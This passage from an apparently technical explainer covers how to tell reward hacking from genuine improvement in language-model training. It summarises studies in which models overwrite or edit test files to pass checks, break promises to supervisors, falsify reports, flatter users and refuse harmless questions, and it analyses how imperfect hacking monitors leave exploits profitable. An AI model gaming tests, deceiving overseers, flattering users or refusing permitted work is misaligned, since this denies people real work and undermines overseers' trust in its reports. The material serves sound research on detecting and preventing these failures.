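For best-of-N, a researcher can get the whole curve from one pool of responses. They draw several thousand responses per prompt from the starting model, score each with the proxy and the gold judge, and calculate the average gold score for every N up to the size of the pool. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the threshold from such scores. Reinforcement learning takes more work to check, because the gold judge has to score new responses at every checkpoint.

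### How a rare exploit turns the curve

Suppose a model has a useful trait and an exploit. The useful trait starts in 20% of responses and adds 2 points of proxy reward and 1 point of gold quality. The exploit starts in 0.1% and adds 3 points of proxy reward but subtracts 2 points of gold quality. The traits occur independently and their effects add up. As before, the odds of a trait grow by a factor of exp(β × its reward tilt), where β is again the reward weight:

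| Dose (β) | Useful trait | Exploit | Average proxy reward | Average gold quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 64.9% | 2.0% | 1.36 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 93.2% | 28.8% | 2.73 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 4.65 | −0.79 |

At first the exploit is too rare to matter, and quality rises with the useful trait. By β = 2 the useful trait has little room left to grow, while the exploit is spreading quickly, so quality falls. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

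Stopping at the peak does not avoid the exploit. At β = 1, the best of these four doses, the exploit is already about twenty times as common as at the start. The true peak is between the measured doses, at β ≈ 1.37, where quality reaches 0.68 and the exploit is 57 times as common as at the start. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest gold score would release a model with the exploit in almost 6% of its responses.

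This would also be hard to predict, because a sample of 500 responses from the starting model has about a 60% chance of containing no example of the exploit.

### Turning points in current training

Many developers now train with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the weighted share it meets is the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, grade responses to a separate set of 1,000 health questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to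 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

Part of the smaller fall could come from picking the highest of 30 noisy measurements. If the true curve were flat and each measurement had an independent error of about one point, the highest would still be about two points above the average. The fall in science is far too large to explain this way, and the medical falls were somewhat larger than two points at all three model sizes. A researcher can avoid this problem by using half the prompts to locate the peak and the other half to measure the fall.

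Quality also rose and then fell in a creative-writing experiment that used a different training method. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained a writer model toward a judge model's choices between pairs of stories. With one judge that reasoned before choosing, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and had dropped to 501 by step 460, though that judge's own rating of the stories went up. On the usual Elo scale, a drop of that size means the gold judge would prefer the peak version's story about 85% of the time. An off-the-shelf judge, which lacked the first judge's additional training, led to a lower peak but a higher final rating of 542. Comparing only the final checkpoints would therefore reverse the two judges' ranking by peak rating.

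The gold judge in this experiment was itself a model, trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't establish its reliability on stories written by an optimized model.

Quality can also fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. With only 84 test questions, the first drop could easily be chance. But on a set of 320 questions, the final model got 141 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the original's mistakes. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

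### Exploits without a fall

A trait may be an exploit even if quality never falls, because an exploit can grow without lowering average quality. If the exploit in the worked example had no effect on gold quality, average quality would rise from 0.20 to 0.65, 0.93 and 0.99. The proxy would still overvalue the exploit by 3 points, and 89% of responses would contain it by β = 3. Larger gains can hide the harm from an exploit that does lower quality, as happened with flattery in the earlier example with checking. The run may also end before quality starts to fall; someone who stopped the worked example at β = 1 would see quality triple and miss the later fall.

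Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that exploitation can grow while gold quality stays flat. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics and used three leading models as reference judges to check the training judge's work. At each checkpoint, they calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. The reference score improved a little and then leveled off. Someone who looked only at that score might have concluded that training had stopped helping but was doing no harm.

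A repeat of the training used a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, an outside set of medical conversations, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, so it showed no turning point on this measure.

The model trained with the stronger judge got the opposite result under a different gold judgment. The three reference judges preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct and 2.9 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, so the model had little incentive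 to leave anything out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only the original model and a trained checkpoint this way, so we don't know whether quality judged without rubrics fell from the start or rose first.

Claims that a method prevents hacking need the same scrutiny. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin et al., 2026) replaces a single reward score with several dimensions of preference and reports that this resisted reward hacking over extended training. The resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on a standard chat benchmark, compared with 41.9% with a single-score reward of the same size. This is good evidence that its responses were better overall, but its training could still have rewarded some trait too much.

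### Falls without an exploit

The fall may come from errors in the gold judge's scoring. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift the curve by a constant and couldn't bend it downward, which is true if the bias is the same for every response. But if the judge wrongly takes 10 points off any answer with a bulleted list, and the share of answers with lists rises from 20% to 80%, the average gold score falls by 6 points even though no answer got worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change as the model does, and they looked for other evidence, such as which criteria the training judge wrongly credited. Comparing the gold judge's verdicts with careful human readers' verdicts at both a low and a high dose would test this more directly.

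Training can also go wrong for technical reasons. An overly large update can damage a model's general abilities, or a length limit can cut off responses that have grown longer. In one agent's training run, described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the training score rose between steps 500 and 1,000 while the share of held-out answers that exactly matched the reference fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum length did not prevent another collapse, so the length limit was probably not the cause. *What Broke & Why* concludes that the root cause was the structure of the reward. This fits the agent's behavior, which had become busy and well formatted but less accurate. But unstable updates could also explain the decline. Repeating the run with a lower learning rate and a new random seed would help distinguish the two explanations, because a flaw in the reward should make accuracy fall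 again at a similar level of proxy reward.

A fall in measured quality could also come from lost diversity. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that sustained optimization favors narrow, repetitive outputs, and Yang and colleagues saw their model's responses become more uniform and template-like late in training. Whether this shows up in the curve depends on how the researcher measures quality. Suppose a model solves each problem in 40% of its attempts, and the gold measure is whether any of eight attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the score is 98%. If training makes all eight attempts at a problem identical, and they are right on 40% of problems, the score falls to 40%, even though the average attempt is as good as before. Reporting the average attempt's success rate alongside the best-of-eight score would make the cause clear.

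A trait the developer wanted can also go too far. Suppose a medical assistant becomes more cautious in stages:

| Response | Proxy reward | Gold quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without a warning | 0 | 0 |
| Answers with a useful warning | 1 | 1 |
| Refers the user to a doctor without answering | 2 | 0 |
| Refuses to discuss the topic | 3 | −1 |

As optimization moves the assistant down this list, quality rises and then falls. If a researcher measures "caution" as a single trait, it seems like an intended trait at low doses and an exploit at high ones. It is more useful to treat the warning as an intended trait and the refusal as an exploit. The developer could then penalize refusals of harmless questions and keep the warnings, instead of making the model less cautious in general.

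### Tying a fall to one trait

To find out whether a particular trait explains a fall, the researcher can compare the gold scores of responses with and without it at each dose. In the worked example, the comparison for the exploit gives:

| Dose (β) | Share with the exploit | Gold quality without it | Gold quality with it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.65 | −1.35 | 0.61 |
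| 2 | 28.8% | 0.93 | −1.07 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.99 | −1.01 | −0.79 |

Quality rises at every dose, both among responses with the exploit and among those without it. The overall average falls only because a growing share of responses contain the exploit. If unstable training or a length limit had caused the fall, quality would probably have dropped among responses without the exploit too.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much each trait changed average quality between β = 1 and β = 2. The exploit spread by 26.8 percentage points and lowered quality by 2 points each time it appeared, which reduced the average by 0.54. Growth in the useful trait raised the average by 0.28, offsetting only about half of that loss and leaving the observed fall of about 0.25.

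With real data, responses that contain a trait may be worse for other reasons. A model might flatter users mainly when it can't answer their question. Flattering responses would then get low gold scores even if the flattery did no harm. If later checkpoints were also worse at answering, flattery would seem to explain a fall in quality that it didn't cause. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes differences between easy and hard questions, but not between good and bad attempts at the same question. To remove those too, the researcher needs the rewritten pairs described earlier, made from responses at doses on both sides of the turning point. If removing the flattery raises the gold score by only 0.1 points, and the share of responses that flatter rose by 30 percentage points, flattery explains a fall of about 0.03 points, and the researcher should look for another cause of the rest.

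## Change the reward and keep the dose fixed

The checks so far examine a model trained on a single reward. A more direct test is to train the model again with the same amount of optimization, but with the suspected flaw removed from the reward, and see whether the trait still grows. This requires at least one more training run, and usually several.

### The design

Suppose the suspect trait is flattery. The experiment has four steps:

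1. Start two arms from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts, algorithm, number of steps and KL penalty.
2. Keep the original reward in the control arm. In the other arm, change the reward so that two responses that differ only in flattery get the same score.
3. Run each arm with at least three random seeds.
4. Measure flattery and gold-judged quality in both arms, on new prompts.

The quality measurement is essential because an intended trait also stops growing when it no longer earns reward. In the earlier example, checking an answer and flattering the user earned the same proxy reward, but only checking improved real quality. At a dose of β = 3, the idealized formula gives:

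| Reward | Responses that check | Responses that flatter | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4% | 83.4% | 0.42 |
| Nothing for flattery | 83.4% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Nothing for checking | 20.0% | 83.4% | −0.22 |

Flattery and checking each stay at 20% when they are no longer rewarded, so a researcher who measured only these traits would treat them alike. But removing the reward for flattery raises quality, while removing the reward for checking lowers it.

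The four sources of growth make different predictions:

| Source of growth | Trait, once it earns no reward of its own | Quality, compared with the control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Intended trait | stops growing | lower |
| Exploit | stops growing | the same or higher |
| Hitchhiker | keeps growing | about the same |
| Training algorithm | keeps growing | about the same |

The researcher can run best-of-N selection with the original reward to distinguish a hitchhiker from a side effect of the training algorithm. A hitchhiker should still become more common, while a side effect should disappear.

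The table works poorly for a trait that helps a little but earns far too much reward, such as encouragement for a nervous cook. Removing the reward for encouragement may lower quality, which makes encouragement look like an intended trait. Comparing the proxy's preferences with the judges' on rewritten pairs is a better check in that case.

A large enough penalty makes any trait rarer, whatever caused it to grow, so subtracting one is no substitute for making the reward neutral. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps a trait at its starting frequency. It is (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's responses with the trait and m₀ is the same average over those without it. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed.

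In the earlier example, exclamation marks earned no reward themselves but were more common in flattering responses. At β = 3, a penalty of 0.38 points on exclamation marks would hold them at 20% instead of letting them reach 44%. Flattery would still reach 78%, nearly the same as without the penalty.

### A coding task with and without a loophole

A 2025 benchmark built on the open model Qwen3-4B comes close to this design. The researchers used GRPO to train the model on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. They told the model in each prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. In one arm, the model could replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests() in its answer. The control arm used the same problems without this loophole.

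The researchers counted a response as reward hacking if its code failed the real tests but passed the test function that the model had written. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. When trained with the loophole, it learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run they observed. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of evaluation cases. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still overwrote the test function. The evaluation varied the function's name, so the model had learned more than to write one particular name. In the control arm, hacking stayed at about zero.

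The control arm shows that reinforcement learning on programming problems doesn't generally make this model write its own test functions, since that behavior grew only when the loophole was available. Only code that fails the real tests counts as hacking, which also settles the question of quality.

The researchers then tried to repair the reward while leaving the loophole open. A monitor flagged hacking responses, and each flag subtracted as many points as a correct solution earned. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about zero. The trained models also solved more problems than those from the control arm, so the penalty didn't reduce coding ability.

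An imperfect repair can leave the exploit profitable. A solution that passed earned 3.5 points, including half a point for correct formatting, and a well-formatted wrong answer earned 0.5. If the monitor catches nine out of ten hacks, hacking earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

on average, which is still better than a wrong answer. In one run with a monitor of 90% accuracy, hacking did take over. A researcher who saw only that run might have concluded that the loophole was not the cause. By the same arithmetic, a penalty of 3.4 points instead of 3 would have brought the average for hacking down to 0.44.

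The researchers also tried dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. Even with a perfect monitor, hacking rose gradually to 0.9%. Correct solutions that also overwrote the test function still earned full reward, and overwriting continued to become more common.

These runs also show why one seed per arm isn't enough. Most repaired runs either never hacked or ended up hacking in 40–60% of responses. If a third of runs end up hacking, the chance of missing it is 67% with one run, 30% with three, and about 2% with ten. More seeds are affordable at this scale. A run took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, and the more expensive runs, which used an extra GPU, cost about $60 each.

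### Sorting prompts by reward tilt

An easier version of the experiment keeps the same reward and compares prompts where that reward already favors different behavior. Shapira and colleagues did this with factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer.

For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. They scored all 128 with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed with the user's error had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user asked "Are you sure?"

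They then split the prompts by the sign of this reward tilt and ran best-of-N selection with responses from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the tilt favored agreement and fell on the others. Both groups had the same selection method and doses, so the direction of the change depended on what the reward favored and can't be explained by more optimization alone.

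This may also help explain why published sycophancy curves conflict. Suppose the reward is higher for agreeing with the user's error on 35% of prompts, where sycophancy rises by 20 percentage points, and higher for correcting it on the other 65%, where sycophancy falls by 15 points. The overall rate falls by almost 3 points, so a dose-response test on the average would not detect that the reward encourages agreement with errors on 35% of prompts.

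Because the user is wrong on these prompts, a tilt toward agreement is probably an error in the reward. But Shapira and colleagues warn that the instruction to support the user may also have made responses more encouraging or assertive, and they didn't control for length. The prompts also weren't assigned to the groups at random. Rewriting each response to reverse only its agreement, then sorting the prompts again, would show how much of the tilt comes from style.

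### Editing a learned reward model

In a coding environment, the developer can close a loophole by changing a few lines of code. A learned reward model has no line of code that awards points for headings, so the developer has to retrain it, and retraining can change its scores in many other ways.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, handled this with a placebo. They retrained a reward model on its original 3,000 comparisons plus 2,997 new pairs. Most of the new pairs were two versions of the same response, one of which lacked a single feature: headings and bold text, list markers, a closing summary or a list of outside resources. For the placebo, the labels matched the original reward model's preferences. For eight other reward models, the researchers shifted the labels to raise the reward for some features and lower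 it for others. They trained all nine on the same pairs in the same order, and only the labels differed.

They then trained each of six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model against each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs of 200 steps each. Within each version, the runs shared their starting weights, random seed and order of prompts.

Before starting the runs, they forecast each change from responses they had already sampled:

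change in trait ≈ k × Cov(trait, new reward − old reward).

This is the earlier covariance formula applied to the difference between two rewards, and k reflects how far training moves the model. For six of the eight edited reward models, the forecast's direction was correct in all 20 cases where it had the same sign for every starting version. The forecast also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. Changing the reward while holding the number of steps fixed was enough to make formatting more or less common.

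The researchers also switched some runs to three reward models that were better in the ordinary sense. Two of these had the same base model as the original but were trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons instead of 3,000. Formatting and length increased under all three, compared with runs that kept the original reward model. But the gold score, an average from two stronger reward models, also rose, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores shrank.

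This makes it harder to treat headings as an obvious exploit. Perhaps some of the extra formatting and length was useful, and the better reward models correctly scored it higher. But the gold judges are also learned reward models and may share a bias toward formatting. Human comparisons of responses with and without the headings could distinguish the two explanations.

### Forecasting the effect of a new reward

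The AI company Reflection used a similar forecast while training Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats behaviors under GRPO like competing variants in a population.

Let p be the share of responses with a trait. Let g be the difference in average reward between responses with and without it, measured in standard deviations among responses to the same prompt. The equation follows in three steps:

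1. GRPO measures each response against its group's average. Responses with the trait are therefore (1 − p)g above the average, and the others are pg below it.
2. The push on each kind of response is proportional to its frequency times its distance from the average. This gives +p(1 − p)g for responses with the trait and −p(1 − p)g for the others.
3. The log-odds of the trait change by the difference between the two pushes, or 2c × g × p(1 − p) per step, where c is a constant for the training recipe.

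In the ideal formula, a constant reward tilt raises the log-odds at a steady rate. Here, by contrast, a trait found in 1% of responses gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them, because training rarely samples it. A curve can therefore start with a long flat stretch even when the tilt is strong.

Reflection fitted c on one completed run, then measured p and g before training from a few dozen groups of scored responses. Across 318 runs, a version of the equation for the reward itself predicted the gain in each component of the reward with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler forecast, based only on the best score the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46.

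Those 318 runs tested forecasts of reward gains, not of misbehavior. According to the report, the same equation and constant correctly predicted whether particular misbehaviors would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used such predictions to choose filters and reward changes that suppressed rigid response templates and unnecessary formatting. This is useful evidence from a large model, but predicting whether a behavior will spread or shrink is easier than predicting how fast.

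*SimHack* (2026) replaces the single equation with a simulation. For each training prompt, it tracks the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack the reward or do something else. It repeatedly draws simulated responses and updates these probabilities, using dynamics learned from a few real runs. The simulation is meant to predict when hacking will become detectable under an untried training recipe.

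Forecasts of this kind can save a developer many failed repairs, but they apply equally to intended traits, exploits and hitchhikers, so the developer can't use them to tell the three apart.

### Changing the model's belief about the grader

Another variant changes what the model believes the grader rewards, while keeping the reward and the amount of reinforcement learning fixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training.

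The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. For a second copy, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code from prompts that didn't remind them of the documents. If double quotation marks are much more common in the first copy's code, the model tends to follow the grader over the users.

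The opposing preference is necessary because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials without it, the method couldn't identify which authority a specially trained test model was meant to please. The documents also never showed an AI system acting on the preferences, so the copies had no such behavior to imitate.

The main experiment covered three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Covering both directions of each preference required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints more strongly followed the grader over each of the other authorities, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

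A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
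|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The documents did not cause the dishonesty behind the 87%, since the late checkpoint already broke the promise at about that rate before the fine-tuning. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

This is still a curve over training, but each point shows the effect of an intervention rather than how often a trait appears. That effect measures whether a trait depends on the model's beliefs about a grader, which is different from whether the trait is an exploit. A model can flatter users out of a trained habit, without any belief about a grader. Changing its beliefs would then leave the flattery unchanged, even if training had rewarded flattery too much. Conversely, a model might write correct code only because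 it expects a grader to reward it.

The method did reasonably well on models whose training was known. It usually identified the right authority for test models trained to please the grader, users or leadership, but for the user-pleasing model, its results pointed slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack tests. On one coding feature, its average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

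A null result is hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task. Fine-tuning could also change the model in unintended ways. The evidence that sensitivity to the grader increases comes from a single training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that the method will keep working on models capable enough to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

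### When the dose is not really fixed

An equal number of steps doesn't guarantee an equal dose. In the example with checking and flattery, removing the reward for flattery lowers the standard deviation of the reward from 0.57 to 0.40. GRPO normally divides by this standard deviation, so each response that checks its answer is reinforced about 40% more strongly. Checking then grows faster in the repaired arm, and part of the improvement in quality comes from the larger dose.

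Wang and colleagues found a related problem. They forecast how each of six edits would change the gap between proxy and gold scores. Their forecasts ranked the edits almost perfectly over steps 20 to 30 (rank correlation 0.94), but by steps 160 to 200 the observed ranking had largely reversed (−0.77). Starting every arm with the same spread of rewards didn't prevent the reversal. The gap grew most in runs that had moved furthest from their starting point, especially after an edit that made headings less rewarding. The ranking of the three ordinary upgrades didn't reverse.

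A researcher should therefore record KL divergence in both arms and compare them at equal divergence as well as at equal steps. A 30-step comparison takes little compute, but it can make the wrong repair look better.

### When the repair changes other traits

Fixing one flaw in a reward model can expose another. Two of the eight edited reward models in that study rewarded closing summaries more and headings less. Responses grew longer until 48% hit the length limit under one model and 30% under the other. A developer who wanted fewer headings would have got them, but many responses would have been cut off before they were finished.

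The features can also substitute for each other in the reward. When Wang and colleagues deleted headings and bold text from responses, the original reward fell by 0.17 standard deviations. Deleting list markers lowered it by only 0.03, but deleting both lowered it by 0.49. Testing list markers alone would suggest that they barely affect the reward, but deleting them after the headings and bold text lowered it by another 0.31.

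*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that finds new exploits during training and penalizes them. Some rarer behaviors disappeared within a few steps, while others persisted despite their penalties. This persistence doesn't rule out the reward as the cause, because the penalty may be too small or the detector may miss cases.

A repair can also make a hitchhiker disappear. If the developer removes the reward for flattery, the exclamation marks stop growing too, and quality improves. The prediction table would then classify the marks as an exploit, although they earned no reward of their own in either arm. The table applies only when the change in reward targets the trait itself. The hint-following experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows that a trait can also stop growing under an unchanged reward, if new training data changes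 which responses tend to be correct.

The length results from Wang and colleagues show the same difficulty. They didn't edit the reward for length, but length changed when they edited the reward for formatting. A forecast based only on the four features' own rewards explained 7% of the changes in length, while a forecast based on the whole change in reward explained 84%. They attribute the difference to longer responses containing more of the formatting that the new reward favored.

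### When the result does not carry over

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a reason for caution when they test a repair on a small model before training a large one. The models in the study had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but they could also edit the problem file and the test file. All eight trained with the same flawed reward, and only two learned to exploit it.

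The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now cheated in 96% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B still almost never did. If a developer had used the Llama model as a stand-in, the trait wouldn't have grown in either arm, and the flawed reward would have looked harmless.

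Models can also exploit the same flaw in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to cheat without the examples, changed the problem, usually by replacing the target with a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test. Locking the test file would have stopped the larger model's method but not the smaller one's.

If a developer can't repeat a full training run, starting both arms from a late checkpoint of the same model and training each for a few hundred steps is better than using a stand-in. By that checkpoint, the trait may already be so common that it has little room to grow in the control arm. The developer can instead look for a decline under the repaired reward, but the decline may be slow. A neutral reward doesn't penalize flattery, so only the KL penalty pulls the model back toward its original behavior.

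## Reach a verdict on a deployed chat model

Meta and OpenAI have each released a chat model trained partly on its users' approval, and each model picked up habits its developer disliked. Meta published enough numbers to support a fairly firm verdict on one habit. OpenAI's account is frank but has almost no numbers, so any verdict on its model has to be weaker.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a response, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a response would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same weights on a helpfulness reward (0.7) and a safety reward (0.3), but different weights on the heart reward. In an A/B test, they randomly assigned users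 to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on the heart reward | Hearts, compared with baseline | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 (moderate) | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 (aggressive) | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Meta wanted more hearts but not more goodbyes. Both rose with the weight, so a dose-response test would give the same result for both. Han and colleagues called only the goodbyes reward hacking, and only in the aggressive version, because they had read the conversations. The aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish, and they saw no such repetition in the moderate version.

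That is a sensible reason, but it is a judgment of quality that doesn't rely on the curve. The two versions also differ less clearly than the verdict suggests. More than 60% of the increase in goodbyes had occurred by the moderate weight, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The appendix's examples comparing the moderate version with the baseline include a reply that answers a greeting with a farewell, and Han and colleagues remark there that some responses feel like reward hacking.

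The increase in hearts is uncertain at the moderate weight. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of responses, so a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts at baseline, 1,097 at the moderate weight and 1,280 at the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the increase at the moderate weight runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one user can leave many hearts. The 28% increase at the aggressive weight is much more certain.

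### How hearts came to reward goodbyes

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Han and colleagues noticed that people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. A satisfied user says thanks, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user taps the heart. The pleasant ending explains both the goodbye and the heart, much as the mother's age explains the link between birth order and Down syndrome.

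The reward model's training data made this hard to detect. The data had one response per conversation and never two responses to the same prompt, so the model could easily treat a difference between conversations as a difference between responses. A researcher who pools prompts makes the same error when estimating a reward tilt, but here the error may have become part of the reward.

Han and colleagues tested whether unpaired data is good enough. They took a public set of preference pairs, kept one response at random from each pair, and found that a reward model trained on the remaining responses was only 3% less accurate. But because the choice was random, each conversation was equally likely to contribute its better or its worse response, so nothing about the conversation itself predicted the label. The test therefore couldn't have revealed any harm that arises when the conversation does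 predict the label, as it does with hearts.

The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If adding "bye" really doubled a response's chance of a heart, raising the share of such responses from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues found with a sentiment classifier and by reading responses. Response length doesn't explain it, since length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

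Whether the cheerfulness is an exploit depends on what the hearts are supposed to represent. The reward predicted hearts well. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained versions, and actual hearts rose by 10% and 28%, which is close given the uncertainty. The reward predicted good answers much less well, because the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues expected it to help only with tone and style.

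Some evidence also suggests that hearts reflect lasting value. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But people who already like the chatbot would leave more hearts and come back more often even if cheerfulness did nothing for them.

The reward model that produced the falling helpfulness score was also used in training, so the score isn't independent evidence of harm. It may have fallen simply because training put less weight on helpfulness, which had 70% of the total reward weight at baseline but only 54% in the aggressive version. Han and colleagues give much the same explanation. They report declines of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a learned reward mean little when its zero point is arbitrary.

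### What would settle the question

The first step is to separate appropriate goodbyes, said to a user who is leaving, from misplaced ones, such as a goodbye to a user who has just said hello. A sample of 20,000 responses from the moderate version would contain about 400 goodbyes, few enough for people to sort by hand. If nearly all of the extra goodbyes came at the natural end of a conversation, Han and colleagues were right to call that version clean. If most came in the middle, the moderate version had the same fault as the aggressive one, but showed it less often.

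The next step is to run the paired comparison on uninvited goodbyes, with judges who have read the whole conversation. This would take few resources and would measure how much reward an uninvited goodbye earns by itself, which is the most important missing number.

Han and colleagues suggest, but did not try, counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. This might well work as a repair, but it is too broad as a test because it changes the reward for every unhelpful response, whether or not it contains a goodbye. Researchers would also be tempted to evaluate the result with the same helpfulness model that now controls the reward.

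A narrower test would delete farewells from each response before the heart reward model scores it, keep the weight at 0.3, and train again. If uninvited goodbyes are an exploit, they should fall back toward the baseline rate, and independent judges should rate the conversations at least as highly. The test would require substantial compute, since one round of training took 256 H100 processors one to two days. Live hearts would not help judge the result, because the expected loss is about 2% of hearts and detecting it would take around 50 million prompts per version.

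Even without these tests, the uninvited goodbyes are very probably an exploit. They plainly don't help the user, something in the training data would lead the reward to favor them, and they became more common as the weight on that reward increased. It's unclear whether the cheerful tone is also an exploit. No independent judge has compared cheerful and plain versions of the same answer, and Meta may have wanted a more cheerful chatbot anyway.

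### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

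The update changed several things, including memory, the freshness of the data and the use of feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to release the model based on the users' response.

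*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, people whose judgments were not part of the reward had identified the trait before release, which is considerably better evidence than testers' vague sense of unease.

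| Check | Known | Missing |
|---|---|---|
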